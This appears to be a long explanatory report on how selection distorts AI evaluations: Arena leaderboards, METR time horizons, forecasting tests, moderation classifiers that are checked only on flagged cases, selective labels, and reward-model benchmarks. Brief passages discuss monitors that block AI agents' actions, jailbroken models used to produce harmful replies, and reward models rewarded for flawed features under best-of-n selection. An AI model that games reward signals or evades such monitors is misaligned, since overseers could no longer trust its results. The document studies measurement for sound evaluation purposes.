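Showing a pair of models more often need not bias their scores, because it doesn't change the share of comparisons each one wins, provided the prompts and voters are similar. It does make the scores of frequently shown models more precise, and it can give their developers more prompts to learn from. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve.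 Arena objected that the first test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much the model's score on the live leaderboard would rise.

Removing models is a more direct source of bias. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's record covers only the prompts people submitted while it was active. In a simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If D is removed while visitors are submitting only the first kind, the record will show B winning 90% of the time, though B would win 55% with an equal mix. Removing D halfway through the simulation, as the mix of tasks changed, produced a different ranking of the four models.

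### Publishing the best of several scores

Companies can choose which models to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes the highest-scoring of many variants may be picking a better model, but it is also likely to pick one that got favorable votes by chance.

To isolate the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but noise still biases the score if a company can choose the higher one.

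The size of the bias depends on the noise and the number of variants. The intervals for the two copies were roughly ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher score of two identical copies would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 21 points too high.

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to it. The experiment with identical copies and Arena's estimate both suggest that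 luck alone adds a modest number of points, though this can matter when models are closely ranked.

Arena also pointed out that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If old and new votes count equally, half of the bias remains when there are as many new votes as votes that guided the choice, and a fifth remains when there are four times as many. Scoring the chosen variant only on new votes would remove the bias at once.

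In its reply, Arena said it would explicitly mark retired models. It also said that if more than ten variants had been in testing at the same time, it planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The label would show readers that the score might be biased, but some bias could remain after its removal unless Arena also discarded the earlier votes.

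### Timing only the people who finish

METR's time horizons rely on human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reports that METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task, or uses a rough estimate if nobody succeeded. Leaving out people's failed attempts has a similar effect to discarding a model's unwanted runs.

Suppose ten people try a task. Four finish it, in 2, 3, 3 and 4 hours, and the other six give up after eight hours. The average successful time is three hours, but the median time needed is more than eight hours, because fewer than half the people finished by then. The group spent 60 hours in total, or 15 hours per success. An agent that completes this task would get credit for a three-hour task, although most of the group couldn't finish it in eight hours.

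When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, so a ten-hour horizon would become about 13 to 15 hours. Their estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense if the human times are too short by a similar factor for easy and hard tasks, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how quickly it doubles.

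The choice of people also matters. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were unusually fast, the tasks would look shorter than they are, and so would the agents' horizons. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the available data can't rule out, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. The bias would then grow with difficulty, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

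### Forecasting questions that have already resolved

Testing a forecaster properly means asking about the future and waiting, sometimes for years. Researchers therefore often ask a language model about events after some past date, using only questions whose answers they now know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this filter can reveal the answer. Its example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so in a 2025 test the question could only have resolved as "no". A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting.

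For questions about whether an event will happen before a deadline, the filter usually favours "yes". Suppose researchers collect 2,000 such questions and evaluate a model a year later. Half have a one-year deadline, and 5% of those events happen. The rest have a ten-year deadline, and 50% of those events will happen, spread evenly at 50 a year.

| Deadline | Resolved "yes" after one year | Resolved "no" after one year | Still open |
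|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| Ten years | 50 | 0 | 950 |

The test contains the 1,050 resolved questions. A well-calibrated model gives each ten-year question a 50% chance, but the answer to every ten-year question in the test is "yes", so the model looks underconfident on them. A model that guesses the rule and answers 100% would get them all right.

The ten-year questions make up less than 5% of the test, but they can affect the result substantially. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), so lower is better. If both models give the one-year questions a 5% chance, the calibrated model scores 0.057 and the one that guesses the rule scores 0.045, about a fifth lower, though it has no more information about the world.

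Paleka and colleagues found such questions in existing tests. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had already resolved.

They recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by now. In the example, this removes all the ten-year questions, including the 50 that have resolved. The remaining 1,000 are a fair test of one-year forecasts but provide no evidence about ten-year forecasts.

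Writing questions from news reports after the events creates a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. They also write less about a company after it closes, so the test is unlikely to include a question about its later revenue, even though that question would have been reasonable beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that in one dataset of questions written from news, even weak classifiers could use such patterns to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

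### People who stop using a tool

Usage logs record only what people do while they use a system. If dissatisfied users leave, the average result in the logs improves even if the system stays the same. Suppose 100 people each give an agent the same number of tasks. The agent completes 70% of the tasks from 60 of these people and 40% of the tasks from the other 40, so its overall success rate is 58%. If 30 people from the second group leave, the overall rate rises to about 66%.

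Companies increasingly use internal data on agents to measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The most obvious explanation is that the agents improved, but when people choose which tasks to hand over, the rate can also rise because users learn which tasks to avoid or because users who get poor results stop using agents. The second effect is probably small at OpenAI, where the median researcher's spending on agents grew by 62% in one month.

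There is little direct evidence on how much departures distort such figures. In METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards, so about five of the 16 stopped. Becker and colleagues took the high retention as a sign that developers got some value from the tool, perhaps because it made work less tiring. But AI had slowed these developers down on average, so continued use isn't good evidence that a tool saves time. Five people are also too few to show whether those who stop get worse results than those who stay.

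To measure the effect, an evaluator would need to choose a group of users at the start and keep collecting results from all of them, including those who leave. METR plans to keep observing its pool of open-source developers, and this could provide such data if METR also follows those who stop using AI tools.

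## What can be learned when only flagged cases are checked?

A platform may screen every conversation with a classifier, but people usually have time to read only the ones it flags. They can count the false alarms among these, but not the harmful conversations the classifier missed, because nobody has read those. Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the error that results when the chance of a case being checked depends on the result of the test under study.

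Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 conversations. Reviewers read everything it flags, plus a small random sample of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Real violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 2 |

In the 700 reviewed conversations, the classifier caught 150 of 152 violations, a recall of 99%. But the reviewers read every flagged conversation and only about one in 48 of the others, so most of the violations the classifier missed are still unread.

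Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the unread conversations in each group contain violations at the same rate as the ones that people read. Two in 200 is 1%, and 1% of 9,500 is 95 misses, so the corrected recall is 150/245, or 61%. In general, if n₁ conversations are flagged and n₀ are not, and reviewers find violations at rates p₁ and p₀ in the two groups, then

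$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1 p_1}{n_1 p_1 + n_0 p_0}$$

The false positive rate changes even more, from 64% among the harmless conversations that people read to 3.6% among all harmless conversations. Precision is 30% in both calculations because the filter used only the classifier's output.

Corrections of this size also occur in medicine. In a hypothetical example from Cronin and Vickers (2008), *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, correction lowers a cancer scan's recall from 91% to 57% and raises its specificity from 58% to 91%. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that correction lowered recall from 97% to 86% in real data on a needle test for breast cancer. Verification bias used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major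 medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

### Why the corrected recall is so uncertain

The 61% estimate depends on two conversations. If the random sample had contained one more or one fewer violation, the estimate would have been very different.

| Violations among the 200 | Estimated misses | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 48 | 76% |
| 2 | 95 | 61% |
| 3 | 143 | 51% |
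| 4 | 190 | 44% |

Finding two violations in 200 unflagged conversations gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.6% for the violation rate, which corresponds to between 12 and 339 missed violations. Recall could therefore be from 31% to 93%. Reading more flagged conversations wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the unflagged ones. If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged conversations and found 20 violations, the interval for recall would narrow to between 51% and 72%.

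The first row of the table is the most misleading. Finding no violations in a sample of 200 conversations gives a corrected recall of 100%, but that result is also compatible with about 140 misses and a recall near 50%. Cronin and Vickers found this mistake in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% without a confidence interval. Only 122 of the 435 participants had received the definitive examination, and one missed case among those 122 would have lowered the figure to 70%.

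Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10% received the definitive test, mostly those with high scores. The correction worked on average, but individual results were as imprecise as those of a study with 100 people who all received the definitive test, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. The reliability of the correction depends on the number of misses that reviewers find, not the size of the study. In a study of heart scans with 32 known misses, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the corrected recall by only three points.

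### When review depends on more than the flag

The correction assumes that, among conversations with the same verdict, the choice of which to review doesn't depend on whether they are harmful. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that no one can test this assumption from the data, because the information that would reveal a violation is missing. If reviewers also choose conversations based on signs other than the verdict, even the precision estimate can be wrong.

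Suppose the 200 unflagged conversations came from user complaints instead of a random draw, and users complain about harmful conversations ten times as often as about harmless ones. About 18 of the 200 would then be violations. The formula would give an estimate of 855 misses and a recall of 15%, although the true recall is still 61%.

Doctors often can't avoid this problem, because they can't perform biopsies on a random sample of people who seem healthy. But a platform can usually make the assumption true by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations, if its privacy rules allow people to read them.

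Reviewers also need to apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged cases. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were to have an X-ray, while most of those who tested negative only got a follow-up by telephone. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. When de Groot and colleagues used X-rays as the standard for everyone, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. A platform would make the same mistake if people read the flagged conversations and a language model labelled the rest.

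Selective checking can even make a useless signal look informative. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) gives the example of using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Only some forms of this disease show on the recording. Doctors order an invasive examination for a patient with a normal recording only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among the patients they examine, a normal recording can therefore be associated with a higher risk of the forms that don't show on it.

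Schubert and colleagues trained three models on examined patients only. The models' area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.74 to 0.77 among examined patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among unexamined patients. In the unexamined group, the models therefore tended to rank healthier patients as more at risk.

The two figures aren't fully comparable. The first measures how well the models predict which patients needed a procedure to restore blood flow, and the second measures how well they predict serious heart problems or death within 30 days. But the difference in outcomes probably doesn't explain the reversal. Models trained on forms of the disease visible on an ECG still scored 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on a form that often isn't visible scored 0.31.

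A similar problem could arise in moderation if reviewers open a politely worded conversation only when the account has a bad history. Polite wording would then look like a sign of danger in the reviewed data. A classifier trained on those data could score well on them but badly on unreviewed conversations.

### ROC curves from selected cases

Most classifiers give each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but causes more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

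*ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) shows how the ROC curve changes when a classifier selects its own test cases. Cook trained a classifier to predict from chemical measurements whether experts would rate a white wine as good. On a test set of 1,665 wines, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83. He then supposed that the experts had time to taste only half of these wines and chose the half that the classifier scored highest. On that half, the area fell to 0.60.

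The classifier hadn't changed, but the wines it scored as clearly bad were no longer in the test. The remaining wines had similar scores, so they were harder to tell apart. Filtering on the label instead leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged.

When another classifier selects the cases, the area under the ROC curve can rise or fall. In Cook's simulations, half of all cases are positive, and the selecting classifier keeps the half it scores highest.

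| How the test cases were selected | Measured area |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.830 |
| By an equally good classifier with unrelated scores | 0.936 |
| By an equally good classifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.800 |
| By a classifier that can't predict the outcome, with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.863 |

The second row is surprisingly high because the two classifiers in this simulation use different evidence, and the combined evidence almost determines the outcome. If the first classifier selects a negative case by mistake, the evidence used by the second nearly always supports a low score.

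A platform that wants to replace its classifier may compare the old and new ones on flagged conversations that people have already reviewed. Because the old classifier chose those conversations, its area under the curve will look too small and the new one's may look too large, so a replacement that is no better could seem like a big improvement.

Cook also proposes a correction, which estimates how strongly the scores are related to the outcome and draws the curve that this relationship implies. For the wines, it gave an area of 0.81, close to the true 0.83. In the simulations above, it gave 0.829 or 0.830 when the selecting classifier's scores were available. Without them, it gave 0.854 when the scores were unrelated. A platform should therefore store the scores of any filter that decides what people review. The method assumes that the scores and the underlying tendency to be positive follow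 a joint normal distribution. The simulations satisfy this assumption by design, so they don't show how well the correction works when it is wrong.

### When a successful model seems to get worse

When people act on a model's predictions, the easy cases can disappear from its records. Suppose a model predicts the results of 1,000 laboratory tests. It is right 98% of the time on the 600 where its confidence is high, and 70% of the time on the other 400, where its confidence is low. Its overall accuracy is 87%. The hospital then uses the model to advise doctors to skip tests with predictable results, and they skip 540 of the 600. Only 460 tests still produce a result, and the model's accuracy on those is 74%. The model is as accurate as before, and the apparent decline comes from doctors following the advice.

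Corbin and colleagues simulated this with three models trained on Stanford hospital records to predict whether common blood tests would come back abnormal. When the simulated doctors followed all of the models' advice, the area under the ROC curve appeared to be up to 20% lower than it really was. The researchers warn that a hospital could shut down a useful tool because of this underestimate.

The proposed solution is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, doctors still order those tests, and each result counts 20 times in the evaluation. This recovered the true performance at every setting tested, though the estimates became noisier as the system withheld fewer alerts. Withholding alerts also lets the hospital recognise a real decline, which would show up in the withheld cases too.

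A content filter that blocks clear violations automatically and sends only doubtful messages to reviewers has the same problem. The solution is easier here because the platform can block all the clear violations and still send a random sample of them to reviewers.

### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn whether that person would have returned to court, whereas a blocked message still exists and can be read later. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this situation its name. The same thing happens in lending, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of credit models on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate the models are for everyone who applies. A model can also cause the problem when it makes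 the decision itself. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), an outcome appears only when the model's score passes a threshold.

A similar problem arises when a monitor blocks some of an AI agent's actions. Suppose the monitor blocks 30 of 100 suspicious actions, and 7 of the other 70 cause damage. Without the monitor, anywhere from 7% to 37% of the 100 actions could have caused damage. The figure would be 10% if the blocked actions were as likely to cause damage as the others, but then the monitor would be no better than blocking actions at random.

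Researchers have to choose an assumption to get a single number. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several for jailed defendants. One assumes that all of them would have returned to court if released, and another assumes that none would have. A third leaves them out, and others infer their behaviour from similar defendants whom judges released. Each choice also carries a legal judgement. The second, for example, presumes that every decision to jail someone was correct.

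A method called contraction uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to compare an algorithm with a human on known outcomes alone. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. An algorithm picks the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and records show that six of them missed court. If those ten had also been jailed, 80 people would have been free and 12 would have missed court, compared with 15 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

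Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared lenient and strict judges using data on 758,027 defendants in New York City, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. The stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%.

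Contraction can only make a lenient decision-maker stricter, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom every judge had jailed. *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, by Mathioudakis, points out that it also needs judges at the release rate of interest. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to use data on similar released defendants to estimate that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people. That estimate is less secure than one based on contraction, because judges see things that aren't in the records, though the result was similar under fairly extreme assumptions about these unrecorded factors.

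Even contraction cannot help when all the decision-makers agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the agreement as evidence about the missing outcome. This is reasonable if the experts are usually right, but it also counts any mistake they share as a correct answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is more cautious in predicting patients' recovery. It evaluates predictions in the usual way when the outcome is known, and otherwise compares them with experts' guesses about what would have happened.

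Unlike judges, AI developers can often replay a blocked action in a sealed copy of the environment and see what it does. The replay's reliability depends on how accurate the copy is, and it can't show how a real person would have responded, but it can narrow a range like 7% to 37%.

### From a targeted safety test to ordinary use

Developers also check selected cases when they test a model on conversations they expect to go wrong. OpenAI's failure rates for harassment by GPT-5.5 were 17.8% on a set of such conversations and about 0.056% in ordinary traffic.

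The overall rate is a weighted average over kinds of conversation:

$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_{k} (\text{share of traffic of kind } k) \times (\text{failure rate on kind } k)$$

A targeted test estimates at most one of the failure rates in this sum and none of the shares. The targeted and overall failure rates together give a rough upper limit on how common the hard kind is. If GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of all such conversations in real traffic, these conversations could make up at most about 0.3% of traffic, because a larger share would by itself push the overall failure rate above 0.056%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

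Progress on a targeted test doesn't guarantee progress in ordinary use. Suppose that hard conversations are 0.1% of traffic (again with invented numbers).

| | Failures on hard conversations | Failures on all others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| New model | 10% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The new model fails half as often on the targeted test, but its overall failure rate is 50% higher. A developer who published only the targeted test results would report an improvement.

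The production estimate also has a weakness, because OpenAI labelled the replies automatically. A rate of 0.056% means that the system labelled 56 in every 100,000 replies as violations. If it wrongly marked one harmless reply in 2,000, about 50 of those 56 would be false alarms. If it also missed four in ten real violations, the true rate would be about 0.01%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the violations, the true rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times as high as in the first case.

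People could find the false alarms by reading the 56 labelled replies. The misses are much harder to measure. In the last case, there would be 56 of them among almost 100,000 unlabelled replies, so a random sample of 200 would contain none about nine times out of ten. When the sample contains none, the Begg and Greenes correction would give a recall of 100%, although the true recall is 50%.

OpenAI's method replaces only the last reply in an existing conversation, so it also can't show how users would have reacted to GPT-5.5 over a longer exchange, or whether the new model would receive different requests.

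Of the two rates, 0.056% is more relevant to the typical user, though it would still mean 560 potential violations in every million turns. For someone who is trying to get abusive text, the targeted rate of 17.8% is probably closer to what they would see. If each attempt succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, ten attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one disallowed reply.

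## How does selection distort the evaluation of reward models?

A reward model scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. The usual test uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have marked which response is better. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing would get 50%.

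Most reward models are also trained on such pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model that Arena applies to votes. Training and testing both use only the difference between the two responses' scores, so neither constrains how scores compare across prompts. Pair accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test, and benchmark builders rarely draw them at random.

### Dropping ties and disputed pairs

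Suppose people clearly prefer one response in 60% of pairs and disagree about the other 40%. A reward model picks the preferred response in 90% of the clear pairs and 55% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy on all pairs is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55%, or 76%. If a benchmark builder drops the disputed pairs, the measured accuracy rises to 90%.

Part of that 14-point difference comes from the labels. If people split 60 to 40 on each disputed pair, and the label records one person's choice, even a model that always predicts the majority will match only 60% of those labels. The highest possible accuracy on the full set is then 84%, and a score of 55% on the disputed pairs is close to the 60% limit.

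Dropping the disputed pairs can also change which reward model scores higher. A second model that gets 88% on the clear pairs and 60% on the disputed ones beats the first on the full set, 76.8% to 76%, but scores lower than it on the filtered set.

RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models, leaves out some disputed cases. Its creators cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the right one highest, so guessing gives 25%. For questions of fact, GPT-4o judged which responses were accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the items on which the two disagreed, about 30%. The remaining items are probably clearer than average, although both judges could make the same mistake.

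The benchmark does cover ties, in 102 questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, it checks whether a reward model prefers every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

The *RMGAP* benchmark (Zhou and Li, 2026) handles disagreement differently. Language models wrote four responses to each prompt in different styles, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. For each response, they then wrote a more specific prompt designed to make that response the best of the four. Two language models reviewed the items' quality, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. The final set has 1,097 items from 3,371 candidate prompts. People checked a random 20% of the items.

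The two benchmarks therefore test different preferences. The wrong responses in RewardBench 2 mostly contain errors or fail to do what the user asked, while those in RMGAP mostly have the wrong style for the request.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on whether the test uses pairs or sets of four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the best reward models on RMGAP, ranked 70% of the pairs correctly but put the right response first among four only 49% of the time. If the three comparisons in each item were independent, the second figure would be 34%. It is higher because all three include the same right response, so a high or low score for that response affects all of them.

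### Responses from other models

During training, a reward model scores only responses from the policy, the model it helps to train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead if the benchmark's prompts or responses differ substantially from those in training. For example, a benchmark may make comparisons easy by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, while two answers from the same policy are often much closer in quality.

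In RewardBench 2, the wrong responses to harmful requests came partly from weak or jailbroken models, because most recent models refused correctly. Some wrong responses to factual questions came from models told to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with inserted ones. The final set mixes both kinds, so its score probably overstates how well a reward model catches the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

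When Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models, each group of reward models built on the same language model slightly favoured that model's responses. A test with responses from only one model family would therefore favour reward models from that family, which is also a good reason to include responses from many models.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether taking the responses from the policy itself helps. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and treated each in turn as the true human preferences. They then optimised a policy for each of the other models and measured how much of the possible improvement each policy achieved.

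Pair accuracy on the original, mixed responses had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the improvement from best-of-n and 0.61 with the improvement from PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm). Using only the policy's responses lowered the first correlation to 0.64 and raised the second to 0.65, so it gave no consistent benefit.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO, probably because training moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. These experiments used small models from 2024. Their reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, while real reward models differ in more ways.

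A more recent result supports using the policy's own responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing image captions but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. A developer who chose between the two versions by benchmark accuracy would have picked the worse one for choosing captions.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

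In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the response pairs on which reward models disagreed most. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten reward models score the responses. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they then selected the ten response pairs on which the models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each of the resulting 450 pairs.

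The reward models agreed with the judge on between 24.9% and 91.6% of the pairs that involved them. When two reward models prefer different responses, one agrees with the judge and the other doesn't, so the average stays near 50% however good the models are. The ten published figures average 49.9%. A model that scored 24.9% on these pairs could still be right about nearly all ordinary pairs.

The model in last place has the highest score in RewardBench 2's published table. Four reward models appear in the published results of all three tests:

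| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | RMGAP pair accuracy | Agreement where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7% | 44.1% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the top model handles new cases. But RMGAP also uses new responses, and the two newer Skywork models outperform the two older models on it.

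The filter could explain some of the reversal, because it keeps only the most extreme disagreements, so a few large errors can outweigh many small successes. The rescaling also depends on each model's single highest and lowest score, so one outlier compresses all of that model's other scores. The selected pairs will then mostly be ones on which its opponent has a strong preference. Reward models are usually right more often when their preference is strong, so this would favour the opponent. The method finds failures with little effort, but it doesn't show how common they are.

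### Filters on the training data

Developers also use agreement to decide which pairs a reward model learns from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People and language models worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds, and the researchers checked the rest automatically. They kept a pair if their best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise let language models decide. In another check, they kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with either the language models or the best reward model.

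Keeping only the pairs where the reward model agrees with the label would be useless for building a test set, because the reward model would score 100% on it. The filter is more reasonable for training, where a disagreement may point to a wrong label. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and the reward model independently picks the better response 80% of the time. The reward model and the labels then agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels in that group are right. Half of the labels in the other 32% are also right, so the filter discards correctly labeled pairs that could have taught the reward model something new.

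The paper's checks suggest that the filtering helped. Adding filtered pairs improved on the first model, while adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not. Adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed helped further, which suggests that most of those labels had been wrong.

In a smaller comparison, however, filtering only by agreement between language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Some of the benchmarks in these averages also use language models to label responses, so similar filters may have shaped both the training data and the tests.

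### Best-of-n as a filter

A reward model also acts as a filter when a developer uses it. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring response, which may have scored well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose each response has a true quality q, and the reward model gives it the score q + e, where e is an error. q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two random responses, let D be the difference in quality and F the difference in error. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly if F has the opposite sign to D and is larger in size. The signs differ half of the time, and F is larger in half of those cases because D and F have the same distribution. The reward model is therefore wrong on 25% of random pairs, so its pair accuracy is 75%.

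Now let it choose from 16 responses. The variances of q and e add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the expected score of the chosen response is 1.41 × 1.77, or 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it:

$$E[q \mid \text{chosen}] = E[e \mid \text{chosen}] = \frac{1.41 \times 1.77}{2} = 1.25$$

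The average error over all responses is zero, but the reward model overrates the chosen response by 1.25 standard deviations of true quality. The same regression to the mean makes a model do better on a second attempt at questions it failed. The choice still raises true quality by 1.25 standard deviations, which is 71% of the 1.77 that a perfect reward model would achieve.

If the errors have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the pair accuracy is

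$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma)$$

Wen and colleagues write this relationship as an integral and solve it numerically. The best of 16 has an expected score of 1.77 × √(1 + σ²) and an expected true gain of 1.77/√(1 + σ²).

| Pair accuracy | Expected score of the chosen response | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
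| 80% | 2.18 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The least accurate reward model gives its choice the highest score, so a developer can't judge the result by the reward model's own scores.

The formula also shows why accuracy can fall when all responses come from one policy. If their true quality varies half as much while the reward model's errors stay the same size, pair accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, although the model hasn't changed.

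### Rare, large errors

With normally distributed errors, choosing from more responses always helps. At 75% accuracy, the expected true gain rises from 1.25 at n = 16 to 1.77 at n = 100. This can change if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose that a second reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly. The other 1% have a feature, such as an impressive-looking list of references, that earns them ten extra points whatever their quality. This model ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, because it can only go wrong when exactly one of the two responses has the feature. That happens in 2% of pairs, and the model is still right in half of those. But if any of the n responses has the feature, a response with that feature gets the highest score.

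| Responses to choose from | True gain, 75% accuracy and normal errors | True gain, 99% accuracy and rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 |

At n = 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one response has the flaw, and the more accurate reward model gives the worse result. A random test of 500 pairs would contain only about ten pairs in which exactly one response has the flaw, so whoever built the test could easily miss the problem.

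In this example, all the large errors are the same size. If errors can be arbitrarily large, and large errors become rare much more slowly than exceptional quality does, the highest score eventually reflects almost entirely error as n grows. The true gain then rises at first but falls back towards zero.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimisation in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). True quality falls when a policy is pushed too far towards a reward model's preferences. Since nobody has direct access to true quality, they used another reward model, often called the gold model, in its place. Later experiments adopted the same method.

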